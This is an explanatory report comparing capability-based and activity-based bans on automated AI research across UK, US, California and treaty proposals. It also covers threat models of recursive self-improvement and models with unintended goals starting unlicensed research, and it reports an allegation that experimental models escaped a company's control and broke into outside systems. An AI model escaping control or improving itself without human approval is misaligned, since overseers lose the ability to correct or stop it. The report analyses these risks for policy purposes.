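# Capability-based and activity-based bans on automated AI research

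## What automated AI research is and what a ban on it must name

In automated AI research, AI systems design, train, test or improve other AI systems with little or no human work. Nobody has fully automated this research yet, but leading AI companies already give much of it to their own models. Several bills and draft treaties from 2024 to 2026 would ban the practice, but they differ in what they would prohibit. A capability-based ban makes it illegal to build or possess an AI system able to do the research, whatever its owner uses it for. An activity-based ban makes it illegal to use any AI system to train or improve AI.

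Supporters of a ban fear recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one, too fast for researchers or governments to notice a dangerous ability and respond. They also expect people to understand and control less of the research as AI does more of it, so that a system with goals nobody intended could shape its own successors. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports both worries from an expert workshop held in July 2025. Participants disagreed widely about how likely the extreme outcomes were, but most accepted that they were possible and that preparation should start now.

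### The research cycle

A present-day AI model is a very large set of numbers, and training is the process that sets them. A program shows the model examples or gives it tasks to attempt, then adjusts the numbers so that the model does better next time. Researchers look for changes that make the model stronger or cheaper, such as different data, a different training procedure, or faster software. They can rarely predict from theory which changes will help, so they test them.

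One turn of the cycle typically begins when a researcher proposes an idea, say that a model will learn arithmetic faster if it is trained on easy problems before hard ones. Someone writes the code that reorders the training data, and a test that measures arithmetic. Then they train one small model with the reordering and one without, watching both runs in case a machine fails or the training goes wrong. Afterward they judge whether the gap between the two models is bigger than chance would produce, and whether it would persist in a much larger model. Last, they choose the next step, which might be to drop the idea, try a variant or pay for a bigger run.

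*When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, says the field's great new ideas come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, an AI system that could run this cycle alone could speed the field up a good deal without any flashes of genius. But the steps depend on one another. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) notes that a failure at any point can hold up the whole loop, and that the tasks hardest to automate will take a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck.

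Toner and colleagues divide AI research work between research scientists, who form hypotheses, design experiments and interpret unexpected results, and research engineers, who write the code, keep runs going and fix bugs. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives a more detailed breakdown, with more than sixty tasks under six headings: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate.

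### Which steps AI does now

Writing code is the step where AI has taken over most. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released Claude Code, its coding agent. (An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, running programs and reacting to the results.)

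Agents also run and monitor experiments, with uneven success. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves finished models to users. In October 2026, agents working without help finished 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March.

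The clearest example of AI proposing ideas and designing experiments is a project that Anthropic published in April 2026. A team of Claude agents worked on an open problem in alignment research, which is work on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend. The problem was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored each attempt by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They proposed the hypotheses, shared findings and designed every experiment. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic puts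 into production.

Humans still mostly choose what to work on. At OpenAI, high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what agents write, and people still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. To look for signs of change, Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour and showed models the work up to that point. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared each model's proposed next step with the human's. It preferred the step from the best model of April 2026 in 64% of cases. This figure overstates the model's ability, because Anthropic had picked moments where the human choice left room for improvement. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' steps only about 20% of the time.

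An independent evaluation also supports this. METR examined Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026. According to Globaia's summary, METR found that AI speeds up the work mainly by helping researchers and cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training.

In autumn 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company expected to have AI working at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and doing more advanced research by March 2028, The Information reported. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the intern goal. It defines a "research intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The goal for March 2028 is an "automated AI researcher" that works under human supervision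 on both alignment and deep learning, the technique behind current models.

People stay in charge under both goals, and the company says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules that same weekend. Anthropic is vaguer about timing. Its chart of how the company's work has changed gives "20XX?" as the date when AI builds and trains its own successors.

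### What a model can do and what people set it to do

Model weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them and has the computers to run them can do whatever the original owner could do with the model. The weights set the range of things the model can do. Within that range, its actions depend on the people who write its instructions, connect it to data and tools, and pay for its computing time.

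In this report, a research-capable model is one that could carry out a substantial part of AI research if someone set it to do so. A model can meet this definition without ever having been used on a training run. Some programs are used in AI research every day but can't do the research themselves.

A licence here means official permission to hold or use a system only for stated purposes. Suppose a regulator licensed a bank to use a strong general model to maintain the bank's own software. If the bank then had the model design a training procedure for a new AI system, the regulator could fine the bank or withdraw the licence. The licence would also give the regulator grounds to inspect the bank, but it would not change the model's weights, so the model would remain just as able to design training procedures.

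### Four cases

For any AI system that a ban might cover, it therefore matters whether the system could do AI research and whether anyone is using it to improve AI. The possible answers give four cases.

In Case 1, a research-capable model does AI research. For example, a team of agents might plan, code and run the experiments used to develop its successor.

Case 2 is a model that can do automated AI research but is licensed only for other uses, such as alignment research or ordinary coding. The bank's model falls under this case as long as the bank follows the licence terms.

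Case 3 is a narrow tool that could not do research alone but that people use to improve AI. The standard example is an automated search over training settings. Before a training run, someone has to set values such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model's numbers. A search program trains many small models with different values, uses the results to estimate which untried values are promising, tries those, and repeats. It can only search among settings that a person has listed, so it could never propose a new kind of model. Another example is a small language model that only grades answers or filters training data. Toner and colleagues report that developers now use language models as judges in this way on a massive scale.

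Case 4 is a system that is neither research-capable nor in use to improve AI, such as an email provider's spam filter.

| Case | Able to do AI research? | In use to improve AI? | Capability-based ban | Activity-based ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Research-capable model doing AI research | Yes | Yes | Forbids | Forbids |
| 2. Research-capable model licensed only for other work | Yes | No | Forbids | Allows |
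| 3. Narrow tool that people use to improve AI | No | Yes | Allows | Forbids |
| 4. Neither | No | No | Allows | Allows |

Neither side needs to argue about the spam filter, and any serious ban would stop the agents in case 1. Choosing between the definitions means deciding how to treat cases 2 and 3.

Case 2 could be a very large class. Anthropic sells Claude to customers who use it to write ordinary software, and Claude also writes most of Anthropic's own code. If a regulator judged such a model research-capable, a capability-based ban would take it away from all these customers, even those with no interest in AI research. An activity-based ban would let them keep using it and rely on them to stick to permitted uses.

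Alignment research fits awkwardly in case 2. The Claude agents that worked on weak supervisors were doing alignment research by running training experiments on AI models. Read literally, an activity-based ban on "using AI to train or improve AI" forbids that project unless the ban's drafters confine it to capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI systems more powerful or cheaper to build and run. The table assumes that they do. The two kinds of research still require many of the same skills, and OpenAI gives this overlap as a reason to build an automated AI researcher, which "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher".

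The positions swap in case 3. A capability-based ban would not cover the search program or the small grading model, because neither could do research if asked. An activity-based ban would cover both, although researchers used automated searches over settings long before anyone worried about self-improving AI. One episode at OpenAI suggests that leaving such tools legal could matter, because work moves toward whatever a restriction leaves out. In August 2026 the company found early signs that its Astra model might have critical abilities in cyberattack and confined work on Astra to higher-security environments. Over the following week, the computing given to Astra-class training experiments fell by a further 59.2%, while the amount given to other models rose by 17.2%, enough to offset about 85% of the drop. That was a security rule inside one company, and it concerned which models people could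 train, not which models could do research. Still, a ban that named only research-capable models would give developers a similar reason to get more out of the tools in case 3.

### How much automation counts

A ban must set a threshold as well as name the system or use it covers. A capability-based ban has to state how much of AI research a model must be able to do before the rule applies, which requires a way to measure that ability. An activity-based ban has to state how much of the research work AI must be doing.

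Epoch AI already has a rough scale for the second quantity. It rates each research task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At level 1, a researcher might have a chatbot polish a write-up. At level 3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result.

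*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, applies this scale to the company's own research and development. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, messages and documents for July, had Claude investigate how staff carried out each kind of task, and had separate Claude models assign the levels. Claude's grading of its own contribution is weak evidence for any exact figure, but the differences between levels are large enough to show how much a ban's wording matters. In August 2026 none of the measured work had reached level 5, so a ban on fully autonomous research would have stopped none of it. A ban starting at level 4 would have stopped about 26% of the work, and one starting at level 3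 more than 90%. In February, the level 4 ban would have stopped less than 1%.

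## What current bills and draft treaties would prohibit

The current proposals all define their thresholds in words rather than on a numerical scale like Epoch AI's. Small differences in wording determine whether a company would be allowed to build a research-capable model, keep one, or use one for AI research. As of early December 2026, none of the proposals has the force of law.

### The UK bill

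The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill is the most detailed of the bills. The campaign group ControlAI wrote it with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP without a government post make a short case for a new law.

The government declined to support Sobel's bill. Ministers did not think a ban was the "right approach" but left room for narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). Three days after the bill was introduced, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back it (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). Bills from individual members very rarely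 become law, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The second reading, normally the first full debate, was due on 13 November. The Commons took private members' bills that day, beginning with one on homes and planning (UK Parliament, *What's on*, 2026). With the government opposed, the bill had little prospect of passing whether or not the House got to it.

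The wording discussed below comes from ControlAI's May 2026 draft of the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. Sobel's bill appears to share its core. Pinsent Masons quotes a definition of superintelligence from Sobel's bill that matches section 3 of the draft, except that it has "capability" where the draft has "capabilities". The quoted definition doesn't show whether the sections on AI research also match, and Sobel could have changed them.

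The draft bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can displace, subvert or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Most of the bill's immediate effect would come from its limits on "precursors" to such a system. Computing power is one precursor, and designated suppliers would have to record who gets it, how much, and for what purpose. The rules that would affect AI research cover precursor skills and precursor accelerants.

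A precursor skill is a capability whose growth suggests that a system is nearing superintelligence. Section 5 requires the home secretary to list four: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money and other resources, and developing high-risk technology. Each counts only if the AI can exercise it with no person in meaningful control of the steps that matter.

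AI research is not on this list, though a prosecutor might try to fit it under high-risk technology, which Section 5 describes as technology with a substantial risk to public safety or national security. The section's examples are weapons and machines that can cause physical harm, but other technologies can also qualify, and the bill's premise is that very strong AI endangers national security. The home secretary could also add AI research to the list as a separate skill, if both Houses of Parliament approved.

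Section 13 requires developers to take precautions against improving any listed skill. They would have to filter training data, avoid rewarding the skill during training, and manage other capabilities that are likely to carry over into a listed skill. This last duty could limit research ability even if the list stayed the same, because a model that gets better at writing and debugging complex software will probably get better at breaking into it too. But a company that already had a capable model would not violate section 13 by keeping the model as it was, because the section concerns improvement.

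An accelerant is a "technological or scientific objective" that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or more feasible. Section 6 requires the home secretary to list automated AI research and development as an accelerant, and defines it as "the objective of enabling AI systems acting with material autonomy to carry out" a substantial amount of that work. The work includes forming hypotheses, designing and training AI systems, producing training data, setting up rewards, running whole research projects, and designing specialized hardware. An AI system acts with material autonomy if it sets or materially influences the aims or methods of the research, and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage.

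Section 14 makes it a crime to "intentionally engage in activities falling within the description of an ASI precursor accelerant" (ASI means artificial superintelligence).

### Building, using and keeping the model

Section 14 forbids activities, but section 6 describes an objective. The natural way to reconcile them is to read section 14 as forbidding activities that pursue that objective. The scope of the crime then depends on what "enabling" means.

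The wording covers building the ability to do research, provided that automated research is the aim. A company that trains a model on research tasks so that the model can run experiments on its own is plainly enabling AI to do research, and it would commit the offence even if nobody ever used the finished model.

Section 6 very probably also covers using a model's ability to do research. It concerns enabling AI systems *to carry out* research, which a model can't do without computers and instructions. A company that buys a finished model, connects it to a large computer cluster and tells it to design a successor provides both. The company could argue that whoever trained the model did the enabling, because the model was already able to do the research, but that argument is weak.

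Section 14 does not apply to the bank from the earlier example, because the bank keeps its research-capable model to maintain its own software and has no objective of automating AI research. Even for superintelligence, the draft forbids developing, deploying and operating a system but has no separate offence of possession.

The hardest case is a developer that trains a better general coding model and knows that the model will also be better at AI research. The developer could say that its objective was to sell a coding product. English courts allow a jury to find that a defendant intended a result if the defendant knew it was virtually certain to follow, and a prosecutor could try to extend that reasoning here. But "objective" suggests something a person aims for, not everything they foresee. The outcome matters a great deal because the leading companies sell general coding ability. OpenAI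 would find it harder than others to deny the objective because it has said that its goal is to build an automated AI researcher. It could still argue that a system under human supervision would lack material autonomy.

In case 1, a company commits an offence if its agents develop a successor without a person approving the aims and methods before each material stage. With those approvals, it could use the same agents lawfully. In case 2, the draft allows a company to keep a research-capable model and use it for other work, but not to build one for automated research. Case 3 is mostly lawful. A person who runs a search over learning rates has already chosen the settings and the method, so the search program has no material autonomy. The spam filter in case 4 is also lawful.

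The draft is therefore closer to an activity-based ban than its references to skills suggest. But it would also punish building a capability for a forbidden purpose, which the definitions in the four-case table don't cover.

### Research done for other purposes

Section 7 of the bill poses the greatest risk to alignment researchers who use autonomous agents. It contains the main offence, which is developing superintelligence or facilitating its development. Facilitation includes anything that fits the description of an accelerant, so a company that automated AI research could face charges under section 7 as well as section 14.

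Under section 7(3), a person charged with doing this intentionally cannot argue in defence that the work was supposed to bring benefits, that it followed a voluntary code of practice, or that it was "an adjunct to research for other purposes".

Section 6 covers the kind of work the Claude agents did on weak supervisors, and it makes no distinction between alignment research and capabilities research. If Anthropic had run the project in Britain under this bill, a person would have had to approve the agents' aims and methods before each material stage. Without those approvals, Anthropic could not have defended itself under section 7(3) by showing that it wanted safer AI.

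Anthropic could still dispute whether the project met the description of an accelerant. That description depends on the project's objective, and Anthropic could say that its objective was a better way to supervise strong models and that autonomous agents were only a means. A prosecutor would reply that Anthropic had to enable agents to do research to get that result, so this was also one of its objectives. The prosecutor has the better argument, because the words about "research for other purposes" would have almost no effect if any further purpose were enough to take work outside the description.

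Section 7(3) applies only to charges of intentional development under section 7. Section 14 has no list of excluded defences, but it has no exemption for alignment research either. Since both offences carry the same maximum penalties, a prosecutor who expected the defendant to argue good motives would probably charge under section 7.

A developer can also commit the section 7 offence recklessly, and capabilities matter more in that case. The court presumes a substantial risk existed if the developer's work materially improved a precursor skill. If the developer also ignored the precautions required under section 13, and the lapse was connected to the risk, this proves recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary. A company could therefore face the bill's heaviest penalties because of what its model became able to do, even if it never aimed at superintelligence or automated research.

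### Penalties and powers in the UK bill

An individual who commits the accelerant offence could go to prison for life. An organization could pay up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. If it carried on, a court could add a daily fine of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. Failing to take the precautions on skills carries only a fine, at a level that the home secretary would set later. (The draft has a slip here. The section on that fine refers to section 13(7), which is the home secretary's own duty to review the rules, when the offence is in section 13(9).)

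For the main offences under section 7, a court must also confiscate relevant model weights, code and hardware, and normally destroy them. But the draft limits this to items used in, or produced by, developing or running a superintelligent system. A model that can do AI research but falls short of superintelligence might not qualify. Its owner could go to prison for automating AI research while the model remained available for others to use for the same purpose.

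The strongest power over systems themselves is the emergency direction in section 29. The home secretary could order a company to stop using a model because a precursor skill was approaching a dangerous level, even if the company had broken no rule. A direction would last up to six months, and the home secretary could renew it. Research ability alone would not trigger this power, because automated AI research counts as an accelerant and section 29 applies only to skills. To restrict a model just because it could do AI research, ministers would first have to list that ability as a skill.

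All the offences require a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organizational work to take place in the United Kingdom. An American company could therefore train a research-capable model in Texas and sell access to British customers without breaking section 14, as long as nobody used the model in Britain for automated AI research. ControlAI's draft addresses work abroad by requiring the government to seek an international ban.

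### Two proposals in the US Congress

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that defines what it would ban almost entirely by capability (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026). Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, does not mention automated AI research. The bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy an AI system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities matching or exceeding those of humans across a broad range of tasks, or any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

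Defining superintelligence as matching people across a broad range of tasks is undemanding. A general model that could do the work of AI researchers could easily meet the definition, since that work includes programming, statistics, planning and writing, and the model would probably be good at much else. A specialized system that ran machine-learning experiments well and did little else might not meet it.

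A developer can train a model to refuse requests for AI research, so that it shows little research ability in an ordinary test. Someone with the weights might undo the refusals with a small amount of further training. A ban on exhibited abilities would not cover such a model, but the Sanders-Casar wording would, because it includes models that "can easily be modified" to have the prohibited abilities.

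The same phrase could also cover models that are still well below the human level. If a model can do AI research, its owner might be able to have it write its own upgrade, and the better the model is at this, the easier the modification becomes. The summary sets no limit on how much cost, time or skill an easy modification can involve, though the same modification would be much easier for a company with a hundred thousand chips than for one person with a laptop. A regulator would have to set that limit, and the reach of the ban would depend on it more than on anything else in the definition.

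Sanders and Casar would also pause all development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. The pause would stop case 1 because it would cover the development of advanced successors by any method. It would also stop case 3 when people used the narrow tool on an advanced model, but they could still use a search program to tune a spam filter. In case 2, a bank's model would be illegal if it met the general definition, whatever its licensed purpose. The new agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves them.

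In late September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, gave CNBC a summary of the Human Control Over AI Act, which he planned to introduce. Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that the bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency had approved the activity.

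Khanna's bill bans "models", but the rest of the description concerns what the models do. A model that could improve itself but never did would apparently be lawful, and having an agency approve an *activity* makes sense only if the law restricts that activity. The bill would therefore allow case 2, though frontier developers would still need the agency's licence to train and deploy their models. It would probably also allow case 3, because a person who uses a search program to tune a model is the one improving it.

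The word "themselves" makes it unclear whether the bill covers case 1. If a team of Claude agents designed and trained the next version of Claude, the new model would have its own weights and the agents would be unchanged, so a developer could claim that no model had improved itself. The word "recursively" weakens that claim because it suggests a chain of successors. The bill would be much less open to this argument if it mentioned successors explicitly.

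In Stan's account, criminal penalties would apply to employees who disabled safeguards, shutdown switches, logging or containment, and to anyone who knowingly deployed an unauthorized system. A company that broke the self-improvement ban but kept all its safeguards running might face no criminal charge under either provision unless it also deployed the result.

### Limits on the pace of research in California

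Two California senators introduced bills on 7 December 2026, the first day of the legislative session. State Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act would limit automated AI research by capping the share of computing power that the largest developers may devote to recursive self-improvement, according to the San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Developers would also have to wait before using a new model internally to train others. The state's emergency services office would review both limits every quarter. Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving labs, which he did not name.

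The San Francisco Focal gave a different account a day later in *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026). It reported that the office could step in only after certain findings that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control. The office could then limit frontier research, restrict the use of AI to automate AI research, make developers devote a set share of their computing to reducing risks, or delay the internal deployment of new models. Unlike a standing cap, which would bind developers from the start, a power that depends on such findings might never take effect.

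On either account, the bill restricts an activity. A company could still own a research-capable model, but a delay on internal deployment could temporarily limit case 2 by keeping the company's staff from using a new model even for ordinary software work. The small search program in case 3 does not build successors in the ordinary sense, so it would probably not count toward the cap unless the final bill defined self-improvement very broadly.

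Unlike a ban, a cap on the share of computing used for self-improvement would let that use grow with the company. If the cap were 10%, a company with 100,000 chips could use 10,000 of them for self-improvement, and 20,000 if it doubled its chips. Better methods would also let it get more out of each chip. The quarterly reviews could correct for this, but only if the office lowered the cap about as fast as the company grew. To help the office keep track, developers would publish monthly reports on their use of computing, which independent evaluators would verify.

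California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is sponsoring the bill and connects it to a lawsuit he filed against OpenAI in November. According to The San Francisco Focal, he alleges that experimental models escaped the company's control during testing and broke into outside systems. A cap on self-improvement would not obviously have prevented that, because the danger came from running the models, whatever share of OpenAI's computing went to AI research. A delay on internal deployment might have allowed more time for testing.

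State Senator Jerry McNerney's bill would go further, but only temporarily. The San Francisco Focal describes a pause on "the development of recursive self-improvement technology", and KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) calls it a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. Developing a technology normally means building an ability, so the pause might cover training a new research-capable model even if its developer promised never to use it for AI research. The pause would not obviously require anyone to give up a model they already had. KTVU's phrase could also describe a ban on running systems that improve themselves, and the outcome of case 2 depends on which meaning applies. A separate McNerney measure would require outside evaluators to oversee AI development continuously. The press accounts of the California bills give no penalties.

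### Two international texts

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the groups Khanna consulted, is a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. In November 2025 it published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its Article VIII would require member states to forbid research that makes AI more capable or more efficient to develop, whether people or AI systems carry it out. Unlike the national and state proposals, Article VIII therefore does not have to define what it means for AI to do the research.

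A company could not get around Article VIII by hiring people to approve each stage, because the article also bans restricted research done by people. This makes it much more severe than an activity-based ban. If the search over learning rates in case 3 served restricted research, Article VIII would forbid it, and would also forbid a graduate student from trying the same learning rates by hand. The bank in case 2 could use its model for software maintenance without breaking Article VIII, although other parts of the agreement limit the training runs that could produce such a model. Alignment research could continue where it did not also advance capabilities. No state has adopted the draft. It sets no prison terms, and each member state would have to make the restricted research illegal under domestic law.

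The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, urges governments to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed it, but it has no legal force. One of its suggested limits would prohibit AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization".

The last four words can attach to different parts of the sentence. They may describe the system, in which case the ban covers any model that is *able* to improve itself without permission. A licence alone would not bring the bank into compliance, though technical barriers that reliably stopped unauthorized training runs might. Or they may describe an exception that lets people build and use such systems once someone has authorized the self-improvement. A licensing system would then satisfy the red line. Governments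 could sign the same sentence and then pass different laws, with a capability-based ban in one country and a licensing law in another.

The table gives the most likely result under each text. For the Khanna, Becker and McNerney bills, it relies on summaries and press accounts, and the final wording could change several entries.

| Text | Object forbidden | Exceptions | Case 2: research-capable model licensed only for other work | Case 3: narrow tool that people use to improve AI |
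|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK bill (ControlAI's draft) | Pursuing the objective of enabling AI to do AI research with material autonomy | Research whose aims and methods a person approves before each material stage; work wholly outside the UK | Allows keeping it; forbids building it for automated research | Allows, if people set the aims and methods |
| Sanders-Casar bill | AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks or could disempower humanity; all advanced AI development during a pause | None in the sponsors' summary; the pause ends once an agency has rules in place | Forbids if the model meets the general definition or easily could | Forbids on advanced AI during the pause; otherwise allows |
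| Khanna's bill | Models that recursively improve themselves or change their own objectives or controls | Activity that a new agency approves once safeguards exist | Allows, with a licence for frontier models | Probably allows |
| Becker's bill | Self-improvement work above a set share of computing; early internal use of new models | Work below the cap and after the waiting period | Allows, perhaps after a delay | Probably allows |
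| McNerney's bill | Developing recursive self-improvement technology, for a limited time | None in press accounts | Allows keeping it; may forbid building it | Probably allows |
| MIRI's draft agreement, Article VIII | Research that makes AI more capable or more efficient to develop, by people or AI | Research that does not advance capabilities | Allows | Forbids for restricted research |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | AI able to improve itself significantly without human authorization | Authorized self-improvement, on one reading | Forbids or allows, depending on the reading | Allows |

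## The case for banning systems able to do AI research

A capability-based ban would take a research-capable model away even from a bank that obeyed its licence. The argument for going that far has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A licence binds its holder. It does not bind a thief who copies the weights, a holder who is willing to break it, or a model that acts on goals of its own.
2. Unlicensed AI research could therefore start through theft, misuse or the model's own actions.
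3. That research could produce something nobody can undo, such as a far stronger system outside human control, before anyone stops it.
4. So the danger comes with the model's existence, whatever the licence permits.

Suppose the bank obeys its licence but an employee sells a copy of the weights. The regulator can withdraw the licence and fine the bank, and the fine may make other banks more careful, but the buyer will still have the model.

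The conclusion does not by itself justify a ban. A ban would also have to leave the world safer than licensing would, and its benefits would have to outweigh its drawbacks. People who accept all three premises can still disagree about whether a ban meets these conditions.

### Who makes the argument

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, comes closest to making the whole argument. He expects that once a company has built a system at great expense, there will be enormous pressure to use it and a "temptation for it to be leaked or stolen". He thinks it is very hard to go back once a system is in use and others can match it. He wants regulators to assume that people will strip out any safeguards they can, and that models will spread even if developers keep the weights private, unless security is very good. He would also limit what systems are able to do, by forbidding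 those "that can autonomously self-improve".

But Aguirre also proposes licences, with higher tiers for more capable systems. In the top tier, a developer would have to give numerical guarantees of safety, security and control before building the system. He thinks people could prevent a runaway to superintelligence if human-level AI were limited to a few organizations that felt no pressure to race. So he accepts most of the premises but does not conclude that every licence would fail.

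MIRI researchers reach a similar position by considering inspections. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), which contains MIRI's draft treaty, argues that governments must act before anyone trains AI that can substantially automate AI development. Until then, inspectors can concentrate on large training runs. Afterward they must also check how people use existing models, which is much harder and might become impossible. This argument does not depend on models being stolen or having goals of their own. The treaty limits computing power as a stand-in for ability, though the researchers would prefer to limit ability directly.

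MIRI's *Summary* (2026) restates the fear behind the treaty, which is that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe, whoever built it. But not all MIRI staff would start with an immediate ban. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) would first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI work whenever governments choose to. Models able to do AI research could exist in the meantime.

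Other supporters of bans apply the argument only to superintelligence. A press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders calls for a ban on creating "systems that humanity cannot fully control". ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* treats the mere presence of an uncontrollable system able to stage a coup as a threat. But ControlAI treats precursors differently, because many also have ordinary uses. A model that can do AI research but falls short of superintelligence is at most a precursor, which is consistent with the group's draft bill having no possession offence.

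### An example with invented numbers

Nobody has good figures for how often theft, misuse or a model's own goals would lead to unlicensed research, so the probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose each of the three has a 1% chance per year of doing so at any one holder, independently of the others. A holder's chance of getting through a year with no failure is then 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 97%, so the risk is about 3% a year.

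With ten holders over five years, there are 3 × 10 × 5 = 150 chances for something to go wrong. The probability that nothing does is 0.99 to the power of 150, or about 22%, so the probability that unlicensed research starts somewhere is about 78%. The table gives the five-year probability under other assumptions.

| Licensed holders | 1% a year for each route | 0.1% a year for each route |
|---|---|---|
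| 1 | 14% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 78% | 14% |
| 100 | More than 99.9% | 78% |

The number of licence holders matters as much as the safety of each one. If a regulator makes every holder ten times safer but issues ten times as many licences, the total risk stays about the same.

The 78% includes cases that would not end in catastrophe, because the research might fail or the police might shut it down. If one case in ten led to irreversible harm, the yearly chance of such harm from each route would be 0.1%, and the combined chance for ten holders over five years would be 14%.

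The result also depends heavily on whether failures at different holders are independent. If all ten holders run copies of the same model, a flaw in its goals may show up in all of them or none. Counting that risk once a year for the whole group, instead of once for each holder, lowers the 78% to 65%. If theft and misuse also happened either at all ten holders or at none, the total would be 14%, the same as for one holder. But any failure would then happen at all ten holders at once, so the average number of failures over the five years, counting each holder separately, would still be 1.5.

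Uncertainty about the 1% figure has a similar effect. Suppose the true figure is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. The average is still 1%, but the chance of at least one failure among ten holders drops to about 54%, the average of 14% in the first case and 94% in the second. Much of the disagreement about licences is about which of the two figures is closer to the truth.

A capability-based ban removes the licensed holders, but it can still fail if someone secretly builds and uses a research-capable model. This could also happen under licensing, but a ban might make it more likely because a company that would have applied for a licence now has a reason to hide. Suppose the yearly chance of secret development is 5% under a ban and 2% under licensing. Over five years, the ban would have about a 23% chance of failing, compared with about 80% for licensing with ten holders and 22% with one.

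On these numbers, a ban is much safer than issuing ten licences but no safer than issuing one. *A Narrow Path* proposes roughly a single licence holder, with all frontier development going through one international body. Aguirre also endorses that plan, though he thinks it would take even more political will than his own.

The chance of a secret project would probably rise above 5% over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in five years. They think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect one with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They would therefore restrict research into more efficient training as well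 as training itself.

*Why a research ban?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defends the same restriction. It admits that no law can stop scientists from thinking about better methods in private, and that some might share results through an underground network. It suggests that outlawing the publication of new AI algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all companies, leaving the rest to police and intelligence agencies. Supporters of a halt are still researching how to detect violations, and MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) previews work on finding training runs spread across many sites.

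### Would the argument ban every dangerous tool?

Licensing can't rule out theft or misuse in other fields either. Someone can steal dynamite from a licensed quarry, and a licensed driver can run people over on purpose. If that risk were enough to justify a ban, governments would have to ban explosives, cars and many medicines. The argument therefore depends on the premise about irreversible harm. Two differences between AI models and most dangerous tools also give it some support.

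First, people can copy systems able to do AI research. A thief who steals a model's weights can make a thousand copies, so recovering one achieves very little, whereas a thief who steals a crate of dynamite has only that crate, which can explode only once.

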